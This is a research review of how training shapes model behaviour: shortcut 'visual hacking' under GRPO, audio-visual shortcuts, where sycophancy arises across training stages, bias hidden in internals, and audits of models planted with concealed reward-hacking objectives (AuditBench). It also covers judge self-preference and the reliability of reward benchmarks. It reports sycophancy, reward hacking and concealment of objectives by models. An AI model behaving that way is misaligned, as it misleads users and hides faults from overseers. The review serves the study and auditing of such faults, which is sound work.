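*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* tracks how a model's use of video changes during training. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos using a GRPO-style method, with the vision encoder frozen. In the test, the model answered 640 five-option multiple-choice questions about the order of events, once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled. The visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stayed the same, and a high score is meant to show that the model relies on shortcuts.

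The score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. The penalty term $h$ is 1 only if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The table shows the results after the score levelled off, as shares of all test questions. The last column is the third minus the fourth.

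| Penalty λ | Visual-hacking score | Accuracy | Correct, unchanged by shuffling | Correct, changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Xu argues that the penalty removes right answers that came from shortcuts and leaves those based on the video, but the reward values suggest that it instead encourages wrong answers. At $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that survives shuffling the frames earns 0.0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At $\lambda = 2$, the correct answer earns −1.0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly than by giving a correct answer that doesn't depend on frame order. Between the first and last rows, the share of correct answers that survive shuffling falls by 0.40. Of that, only 0.13 becomes correct answers that depend on the order, and the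 other 0.27 is lost accuracy.

The penalty also uses the same shuffling as the measurement, so a model could lower the score by learning to detect shuffled frames and change its answer, without understanding the video any better. A different test, such as reversing a video so that the correct answer changes, would show whether the model had learned to follow events.

An answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled doesn't always mean the model took a shortcut either. A picture of a broken cup shows that the cup has already fallen, wherever the frame appears. Sadhu and Cooper make this point about shuffling in general, and in 38 of their 41 comparisons, accuracy with ordered and shuffled frames didn't differ reliably. In Xu's experiment, about three quarters of the answers already stayed the same under shuffling before the sharp rise. As a model gets better at questions it can answer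 from the frames in any order, more of its answers will stay the same, so the rise could be partly a gain in ability.

Starting the penalty earlier seemed to work better, though it didn't reliably prevent the score from rising. Xu took checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps at $\lambda = 1$. The score ended at 0.60 when the penalty began before the sharp rise and at roughly 0.74 to 0.78 when it began during the rise. When it began afterwards, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. In another run with the same penalty from the first step, the score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. Since a high score can come down with more training, 50 steps may have been too few for the late intervention.

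All the runs used one model, and the second seed covered only 80 steps without a penalty. The results for stronger penalties and for timing come from single runs. They show that the reward can change how often answers survive shuffling, but the step at which this happens may differ for another model.

### Seeing an instrument instead of hearing it

Videos with sound allow another shortcut. A model asked which instrument is playing can often answer from the picture. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, tested for this by swapping the soundtracks within pairs of clips. Suppose one clip has a cello, the other has a trumpet, and the question is "Is there a cello sound?" The table gives invented values for the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

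| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello picture | 3 | 1 |
| Trumpet picture | 0 | −2 |

Changing the sound moves the value by 2 on average, and changing the picture moves it by 3. With $E_A$ for the effect of the sound and $E_V$ for that of the picture, the Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

The value here is 3/5, or 0.6. It should be zero for a question about sound. This model wrongly answers "yes" when the picture shows a cello but a trumpet is playing.

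Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that takes sound as well as images, had an index of 0.48 on such questions. HumanOmniV2, which other researchers built from it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had an index of 0.50. The rewards in that training can't have created the shortcut, which was already there, but they didn't remove it. This is understandable because picture and sound agree in nearly all natural clips, so a model earns the same reward whichever one it uses.

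Ma and Lin tried six reward designs, each for 1,000 steps, and none removed the shortcut. Four added a judge's score for the model's description of the picture and sound. The fifth was ordinary GRPO, and the sixth also included swapped clips in the training data. Three of the judge-based rewards increased the picture's influence, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive because the test covered only 31 groups of questions. One judge rewarded visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound, although both had equal weight in the reward. Including swapped clips lowered the index by only 0.02.

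They also considered rewarding the model only when its preferred answer followed the sound and ignored the picture. They checked this reward before training and found that every answer would have earned zero, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Once the model had written its reasoning, swapping the picture or sound had little effect on the final answer, which depended much more on that reasoning than on the clip.

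Changing the training data worked much better. Ma and Lin labelled each swapped clip with the answer its sound supported, or the answer its picture supported if the question was about the picture, and trained the model directly to prefer that answer. On new questions about sound, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.56 to 0.22. When picture and sound disagreed, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often.

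As with Xu's penalty, the training used the same kind of swap as the test, so a lower index was expected. The evidence here is stronger because accuracy on unaltered clips also rose, from 64.2% to 72.3% for questions about sound. The model also improved by 5.8 points on a separate benchmark of imagined sounds, which it had not trained on. Ma and Lin then ran ordinary GRPO for another 8,274 steps, with the same kind of reward that had failed to remove the shortcut. The index stayed where it was, so this training did not bring the shortcut back.

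## Which stage of training caused a behaviour

HumanOmniV2 inherited from Qwen2.5-Omni a tendency to judge sounds by the picture. An auditor who examined only the rewards from HumanOmniV2's later training could easily have concluded that those rewards caused the tendency.

Finding a bias in a reward model is similarly weak evidence about where a trained model's bias came from. Suppose a reward model scores answers that agree with the user 0.05 higher than answers that don't, and before reinforcement learning the model agrees with users' mistakes 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which raises the rate to 71%. Both models favour agreement, but most of the trained model's bias was there before reinforcement learning.

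Better evidence comes from testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to find when the behaviour appears. Researchers can also retrain the model with some of the data removed or altered, as Cai and colleagues did when they reversed the labels used in training their video generators. A third method is to plant a known behaviour and ask auditors to find it, which tests the auditing methods rather than the cause. Researchers have applied all three methods to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, though mostly in text models.

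### Do preferences cause sycophancy?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters like answers that agree with them, reward models learn this preference, and training then makes such answers more common. There is evidence for the first two steps. Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often favour well-written sycophantic answers. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that later papers widely repeated the whole explanation without testing the earlier stages of training.

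The study tested three open text models at each stage of training on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user disputes it. The Perez tests measure how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures advice that protects the user's feelings, for example by avoiding direct guidance. Scores are percentages, and a higher score means the model is more sycophantic.

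| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
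| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points.

The 92% figure understates some of the later changes. On the Perez tests, a model with no tendency to agree would score about 50%, not zero. Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and DPO accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third. OLMo 3's largest gain on the same tests, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement can't easily explain it.

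Comparing too few checkpoints can also mislead. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after an extra training stage, then rose to 53.4% after fine-tuning. A comparison of only the base and fine-tuned models would make fine-tuning seem to have helped, although it more than doubled the score.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly each stage's data activated it. Preference data did not consistently score higher than fine-tuning data, and the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But the number of examples is a poor measure of influence, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones in all three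 model families. Many of the fine-tuning answers also came from commercial models that had already had preference training, so the models may have picked up raters' preferences by imitating those answers. The researchers acknowledge they can't check this.

### Two behaviours with one name

Other checkpoint studies disagree about when sycophancy begins, partly because they measure different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a claim pulls a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". If $p(a)$ is the probability of the model's own answer and $p(b)$ that of the suggested one, then

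$$\text{lead} = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead}_{\text{before}} - \text{lead}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1 in log-probability. A push of 1.5 makes it switch. After training, it might give them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6, and the same push no longer changes the answer. Counting switches would suggest that training had fixed the problem, although the user's claim still shifts the model's preference by the same amount.

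By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training largely kept the ranking of sources and wordings. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the effect had the same direction in the released model as in its base.

The tendency to give in to a user's objections had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model abandoned more of them than its base did. The tendency was already present after fine-tuning. DPO then weakened it in Tülu 3 but strengthened it in OLMo 2.

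This seems to contradict the SycEval results, where base models abandoned correct answers more than half the time. SycEval uses free-form answers and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which may explain part of the difference. Base models are also erratic in conversation. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote the model's first verdict themselves and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the model's average probability of dropping the verdict was 46% after the neutral remark. A test without this control would count that baseline switching as sycophancy.

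Before post-training, most of the 30 model lineages studied already gave way more often than the neutral rate. Post-training then changed this excess by a median of 11 percentage points, raising it in some lineages and lowering it in others. In OLMo 3 7B, the excess rose from 24% to 59% late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of developers adding data that contained instructions.

Post-training had more influence on which questions a model gave in to pressure on. For Tülu 3 8B, predictions of those questions started from the model's behaviour without pressure. Adding results from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models can therefore have similar average scores but fail on different questions, so an auditor can't safely reuse a related model's list of weak points.

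### Passing on sycophancy through neutral data

DPO can cause sycophancy even when the training data is neutral. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

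Of about 260,000 preference pairs, only 11 contain a user correcting a fact, and none show the model wrongly giving in. The labels don't favour agreement in general either. A model judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The difference lies in which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. If model $C$ writes all the preferred answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the implicit reward that best fits the labels is

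$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

up to a term that depends only on the input. Anything that distinguishes the two writers can become part of this reward, even a tendency too faint to notice in any single pair.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs. DPO on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. The answers were the same in both runs, so the labels caused the difference. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, and the log of the ratio between the writers' own sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. However, the test counts only switches from right to wrong, so a model that never accepted any correction would get a perfect score.

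Removing data worked much less well as a test. The researchers used a method that had traced a different fault to particular pairs, filtered out the 60,000 pairs it linked most strongly to sycophancy, and retrained, but the rate of sycophancy didn't fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so enough pairs remained after the filtering to cause it. When a cause is spread thinly over a whole dataset, removing part of the data may not reduce the behaviour even if the data is responsible, and changing who writes the answers is a more informative test.

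DPO thus appears to have had a small effect on OLMo 3 7B on SycEval, where it added 3.3 points, but to account for most of the final rate in this test. For Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, DPO increased agreement with stated opinions on the Perez tests but made the model give in to challenges less often, both on SycEval and in this test. When Blank and colleagues trained it on Qwen-written pairs instead, the rate more than doubled. Whether preference training causes sycophancy depends on the preference data, so a conclusion about the whole stage would average over training recipes with opposite effects.

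### Giving in about images

Vision-language models also give in to pressure from users. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models with 76,800 two-turn prompts, using tactics such as denying that a visible object exists. Models whose vision encoders better predicted activity in the early visual areas of the human brain tended to give in less (correlation −0.44). With only 12 models, an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.15. The study also compared six brain regions with five kinds of pressure, and one significant result in 30 comparisons is no more than chance would produce.

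Models seem to give in more easily about images than about text. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found much less sycophancy after replacing each image with a written description that contained the answer. Its researchers suspect that training on images is too short to make models confident in what they see. That fits the account of leads and pushes, since a small lead is easier to overturn. But a description that states the answer is also easier to use than an image, however long the training.

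According to *PENDULUM* (2025), the work that introduced MM-SY, an earlier image benchmark, reduced sycophancy with both fine-tuning and DPO, but made models more stubborn and less willing to accept valid corrections. DPO can therefore weaken sycophancy as well as pass it on. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines where pressure enters a model's written reasoning, separating its reading of the image from its acknowledgement of the user's belief.

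None of these measurements shows which training stage caused the behaviour. Shah and colleagues, for example, tested finished models and cite research on text models to link the behaviour to human feedback. The stage is harder to identify in vision-language models because many start from a language model that has already been through fine-tuning and preference training, so they could inherit the behaviour before they process any images.

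Researchers could test each stage by putting the same image questions to the original language model, with descriptions in place of images, and then to checkpoints saved after image training, fine-tuning and preference training. Each checkpoint would need a neutral second turn as a control. They could also edit some images so that the user's objection becomes correct. A model that learns to rely on the image should then accept the objection more often on the edited images and less often on the originals, whereas one that learns to resist objections in general would accept it less often on both.

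### What alignment hides

A vision-language model can also stop expressing a bias without losing it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, 60 for each of 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four mostly answered "male", even for many jobs that women usually do. They called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

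To see what the models encode internally, the researchers projected the activity for each image patch into the space of the model's word vectors. They scored each patch by averaging over the 20 nearest words from a list of male and female terms, counting each female word as +1 and each male word as −1. A patch with 14 female words and 6 male words scores 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

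For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the middle layers carried a female signal that weakened sharply towards the last layer, while male signals did not fade this way. The middle-layer signal also affects the answer. In a test with only 20 pictures, removing a gender direction from one layer of Qwen2-VL-7B cut the share of nurses it labelled female from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction changed male answers to female, but adding a random direction of the same size did not.

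The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B also shows the late collapse, in a milder form than the aligned version, so alignment seems to have strengthened a pattern that pretraining created. This checkpoint comparison covers only one of the four models.

The evidence that alignment hides the bias is less direct. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the neutral descriptions to alignment, but they compared only the aligned model's internal scores with the base model's, not its descriptions. If the base model also writes "a person", alignment didn't teach the neutral wording. Neutral wording alone also isn't a sign of concealment, because "a person" is the right description when the gender isn't visible. The results do show that neutral descriptions aren't evidence that training removed the association. This matters to anyone who reuses a model's internal vectors for image search or screening job applicants.

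### Comparing internals before and after

Comparing a model's internals before and after training can reveal changes that its answers don't. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small text models with six preference methods, including DPO and GRPO. They measured how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the model's internal activity. They also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders fitted to two models at once. A crosscoder gives each feature one direction in the original model and another in the trained model. With lengths $\lVert w_0 \rVert$ and $\lVert w_1 \rVert$ for the two directions, the trained model's share of the feature is

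$$\rho = \frac{\lVert w_1 \rVert}{\lVert w_0 \rVert + \lVert w_1 \rVert}$$

A share near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means that it is mostly new. The angle between its directions in the two models shows whether training rotated it.

GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate. DPO made them harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, where it had rotated many shared features. Yet both models scored slightly higher on a chat benchmark after DPO (from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen). Nobody has shown that the internal change affects anything a user would notice. The researchers call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. Their "base" models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't cover the stage where much of the sycophancy seems to arise.

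*The Anatomy of Alignment* goes further by changing the features. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze a text model, Gemma 2, and trained a small adapter on preference pairs. The adapter could affect the model only by strengthening or weakening named sparse-autoencoder features in one layer. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss.

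| Adapter's changes | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All active | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Honesty, safety and ethics features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Switching off the style features did far more damage in the 2B model and about three and a half times as much in the 9B model. The adapter had therefore learned to fit the preference data largely by changing how answers were presented. A behavioural test might show that answers had become both tidier and more honest, but not which change had reduced the loss.

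The adapter shows one way to satisfy the preference data, but a fully trained model may use another. With the adapter, the 9B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.7% to zero, while ordinary preference training with the same method left it at 77.8%.

### Planting a fault for auditors to find

Nobody knows how many faults an audit of an ordinary model missed, but researchers can plant a fault in a model and check whether an audit finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a text model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, and people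 can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, including deference to users who are wrong, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

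With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less, and sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall. Some tools helped with one fault but hurt with another. Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program, raised the number of successful runs for deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered it for a planted concern about animal welfare from 60 to 37.

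How a behaviour was planted affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Faults that nobody planted may be even harder to find, because they can arise from ordinary data.

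A version with images could test whether access to the rewards helps. Researchers might train a vision-language model to accept false claims about charts but not about photographs, then give some auditors only the finished model and others also the reference model and preference pairs. If the fault came from pairs as neutral as OLMo 3's, auditors would learn little from reading them. But auditors with both models could compute the implicit rewards of a correct answer and one that accepts a false claim about the same chart, and see which answer training had favoured.

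## How far the judges and benchmarks can be trusted

Auditors who compare models before and after training usually use another model to grade the thousands of outputs. CLIP assigned race in the matched-image study, vision-language models labelled the people in the video study, and a Qwen model classified which refusals were reward hacking. These graders' mistakes affect the findings. They can create or hide a difference between groups if they are more common for one group, while mistakes that are equally common for all groups mostly make a difference harder to see.

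### How a labeller creates or hides a gap

Suppose a model describes photographs of people from two groups, A and B, and 20% of its descriptions are wrong for each group. A model judge flags every wrong description, but it also flags 5% of the correct ones for group A and 15% for group B. The measured error rates are then 24% for A and 32% for B, and the eight-point gap comes entirely from the judge's mistakes.

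A judge's mistakes can also hide a real difference between groups. If 20% of the descriptions are wrong for A and 30% for B, and the judge misses a third of the errors for B but none for A, both groups appear to have an error rate of 20%.

With $p$ for the true error rate, $s$ for the share of errors that the judge catches and $f$ for the share of correct descriptions that it flags, the measured rate is

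$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Comparing each group with itself before and after training doesn't fully solve this, even if the judge's error rates stay constant. The measured change is the true change multiplied by that group's $s - f$, so in the first example a true rise of 20 points in both groups would be measured as 19 points for A and 17 for B.

### Judges that favour their own captions

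A judge may also grade some models' text more generously than others'. If a judge scores its own caption above a rival's, it may be biased, or its caption may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations with a method called Philautia-Eval. Twelve vision-language models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then graded all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, which gave about 1.3 million scores.

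The method first rescales each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread, so that lenient and harsh judges can be compared. It then does the same across the judges for each caption writer, which removes differences in caption quality. Suppose the twelve judges' adjusted scores for one model's captions average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that model gives its own captions 1.3. Its self-preference score is (1.3 − 0.5)/0.4, or 2.

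All twelve models had positive self-preference scores, with and without the human captions. With them, GPT-4o scored 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.64 and InternVL2.5-8B 3.02. The maximum with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B's rating of its own captions was a clear outlier. The scores don't show how many raw points the favouritism is worth, because a small difference is enough for a high score when the other eleven judges nearly agree.

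A model is a poor judge of its own output. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability. A model may also overrate its own caption because it misreads the image both when writing the caption and when judging it. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood as beehives, added a beekeeper who wasn't there, and gave the caption full marks.

Related models can also be poor judges of each other. Of the 12 scores that four Qwen-based models gave one another, 9 were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, so a judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

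Koyama and colleagues reduced judges' preference for their own captions by fitting a weighted average of five judges to human ratings. The combined judge's preference scores for the twelve models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, while the individual judges' scores for their own captions ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the combined judge's agreement with people hardly changed on one benchmark and fell slightly on another. Averaging can't remove a fault that all the judges share. According to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges often reward a plausible story over an answer that matches the image.

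### Judging a task from one screenshot

Sometimes the evidence is also incomplete. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can tell if an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Each of five judges received the instruction and the final screenshot, answered "done" or "not done", and gave a confidence score. The correct labels came from three existing benchmarks.

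| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task is hard partly because a screenshot may not show whether a file was saved or a background setting changed. The accuracies also mean little without the share of tasks the agents completed, which the paper doesn't give. If agents failed 70% of the tasks, a judge that always answered "not done" would be 70% accurate.

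A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Sumyk and Kosovan use the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's probability that the task is done and $y$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. A probability of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the task is done and 0.81 if it isn't.

GPT-4o's Brier score on the Windows tasks was 0.091, which is hard to reconcile with 29% of its verdicts being wrong. If "done" means a probability above 0.5, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the wrong verdicts alone contribute at least 0.073 to the score. GPT-4o would have had to be almost certain whenever it was right and almost undecided whenever it was wrong. That would make it an unusually useful judge, so somebody should check the figure before relying on GPT-4o's confidence.

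To measure agreement, they use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If both judges call 70% of tasks done, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 86% gives a kappa of 0.67. GPT-4o and Claude reached a kappa of 0.76 on macOS and 0.66 on Windows. Disagreement helps identify the cases that need more evidence, but agreement gives less assurance that a verdict is correct, because two judges with the same incomplete screenshot can make the same mistake.

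### What the reward benchmarks measure

Most reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model picks the answer in a pair that people preferred. Their averages depend on the mix of questions. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, and 749 of them concern hallucination. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), Skywork-VL Reward scores 79.8% on the hallucination pairs and 60.9% on reasoning. Its accuracy is 73.0% over all pairs but 68.8% when the three categories count equally.

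The first Multimodal RewardBench (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers six areas, including safety and knowledge. The best judges scored 72% when it was introduced. MJ-Bench tests how well judges assess generated images for match to the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows ties and attaches a written criterion to each comparison, since a technical answer may be better for an expert but worse for a beginner.

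Training and best-of-N selection usually involve more than two answers, so *You Only Judge Once* introduced MR²Bench. The image part has 240 questions, and people ranked eight models' answers from best to worst. The video part has 495 questions, with rankings derived from about 94,000 human comparisons. The main test is to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the paper's scores from April 2026, with the three VL-RewardBench categories weighted equally.

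| Judge or reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MR²Bench-Image | MR²Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 87.1 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 49.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 69.0 | 74.2 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| The paper's own 4B model | 82.2 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 50.7 |

No model leads in every column, and GPT-5 drops from second place in the first column to last in the second. Its score of 87.1 on MR²Bench-Image may partly reflect self-preference, because GPT-5 wrote one of the eight answers that people ranked.

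Overlap with training data can also raise a score. Li and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that hadn't trained on it. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the other pairs. Jin and colleagues trained on 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, so their VL-RewardBench results also need to be compared between the overlapping pairs and the rest.

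A shortcut can also dominate the scores in a whole benchmark category. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, Li and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 99.8% and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The models' opposite length preferences caused these results, so neither score measures safety well.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers newer systems, with 1,000 pairs each for text-to-image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. In the January 2026 version, average accuracy was 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.2% for GPT-5, 64.6% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 59.7% for GPT-4o. On text-to-image pairs, the older scorers ImageReward (54.0%), HPS v2 (54.7%) and PickScore (58.6%) were close to guessing, and even HPSv3 reached only 60.2%.

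Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating leading models. This matters for older findings because GPT-4o graded the pictures in the Janus-Pro experiments and the selected answers in the work on text-only shortcuts. But the 59.7% figure exaggerates how often GPT-4o errs on ordinary material, because the benchmark leaves out most easy pairs in the three generation tasks. Nine judges assessed each candidate pair in those tasks twice, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed.

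That filter also gives an advantage to judges outside the nine. If GPT-5 is the only judge to get a pair wrong, and does so both times, 16 of the 18 verdicts agree (89%) and the filter keeps the pair. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't one of the nine, so if it is the only judge to get a pair wrong, all 18 verdicts agree and the filter drops the pair. This can't account for all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5, because the lead is largest on the reasoning pairs (79.5% to 70.2%), which came from a different process.

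The reasoning pairs also revealed a bias toward answers with images. GPT-5 picked the right answer 88.2% of the time when only that answer contained images, but 38.9% of the time when only the wrong one did. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 points. Training with such a judge could teach a model to add images whether or not they help.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

Hu and colleagues had seven judges each choose the best of eight outputs. They used two generating models for each of the four tasks, and the correlation between a judge's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was above 0.8 every time. With only seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97, but repeated results this high make a weak link unlikely. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on VL-RewardBench that found a correlation above 0.9 between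 scores on that benchmark and best-of-N accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

Other results are much less encouraging. *R-Align* (2026) compared judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3, a text benchmark, with the performance of models trained on their rewards. The correlation was only 0.366, but it rose to 0.947 for a score that also took the judges' reasoning into account. Li and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy didn't predict best-of-N gains in either direction.

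The range of scores probably explains part of this conflict. The judges in *R-Align* all scored between 73% and 76%, while those in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* differed far more. If the correlation is 0.8 among judges whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the same underlying relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.32 among judges with a standard deviation of 2 points. A benchmark can therefore be useful for ruling out a bad reward model but of little help in choosing between two good ones.

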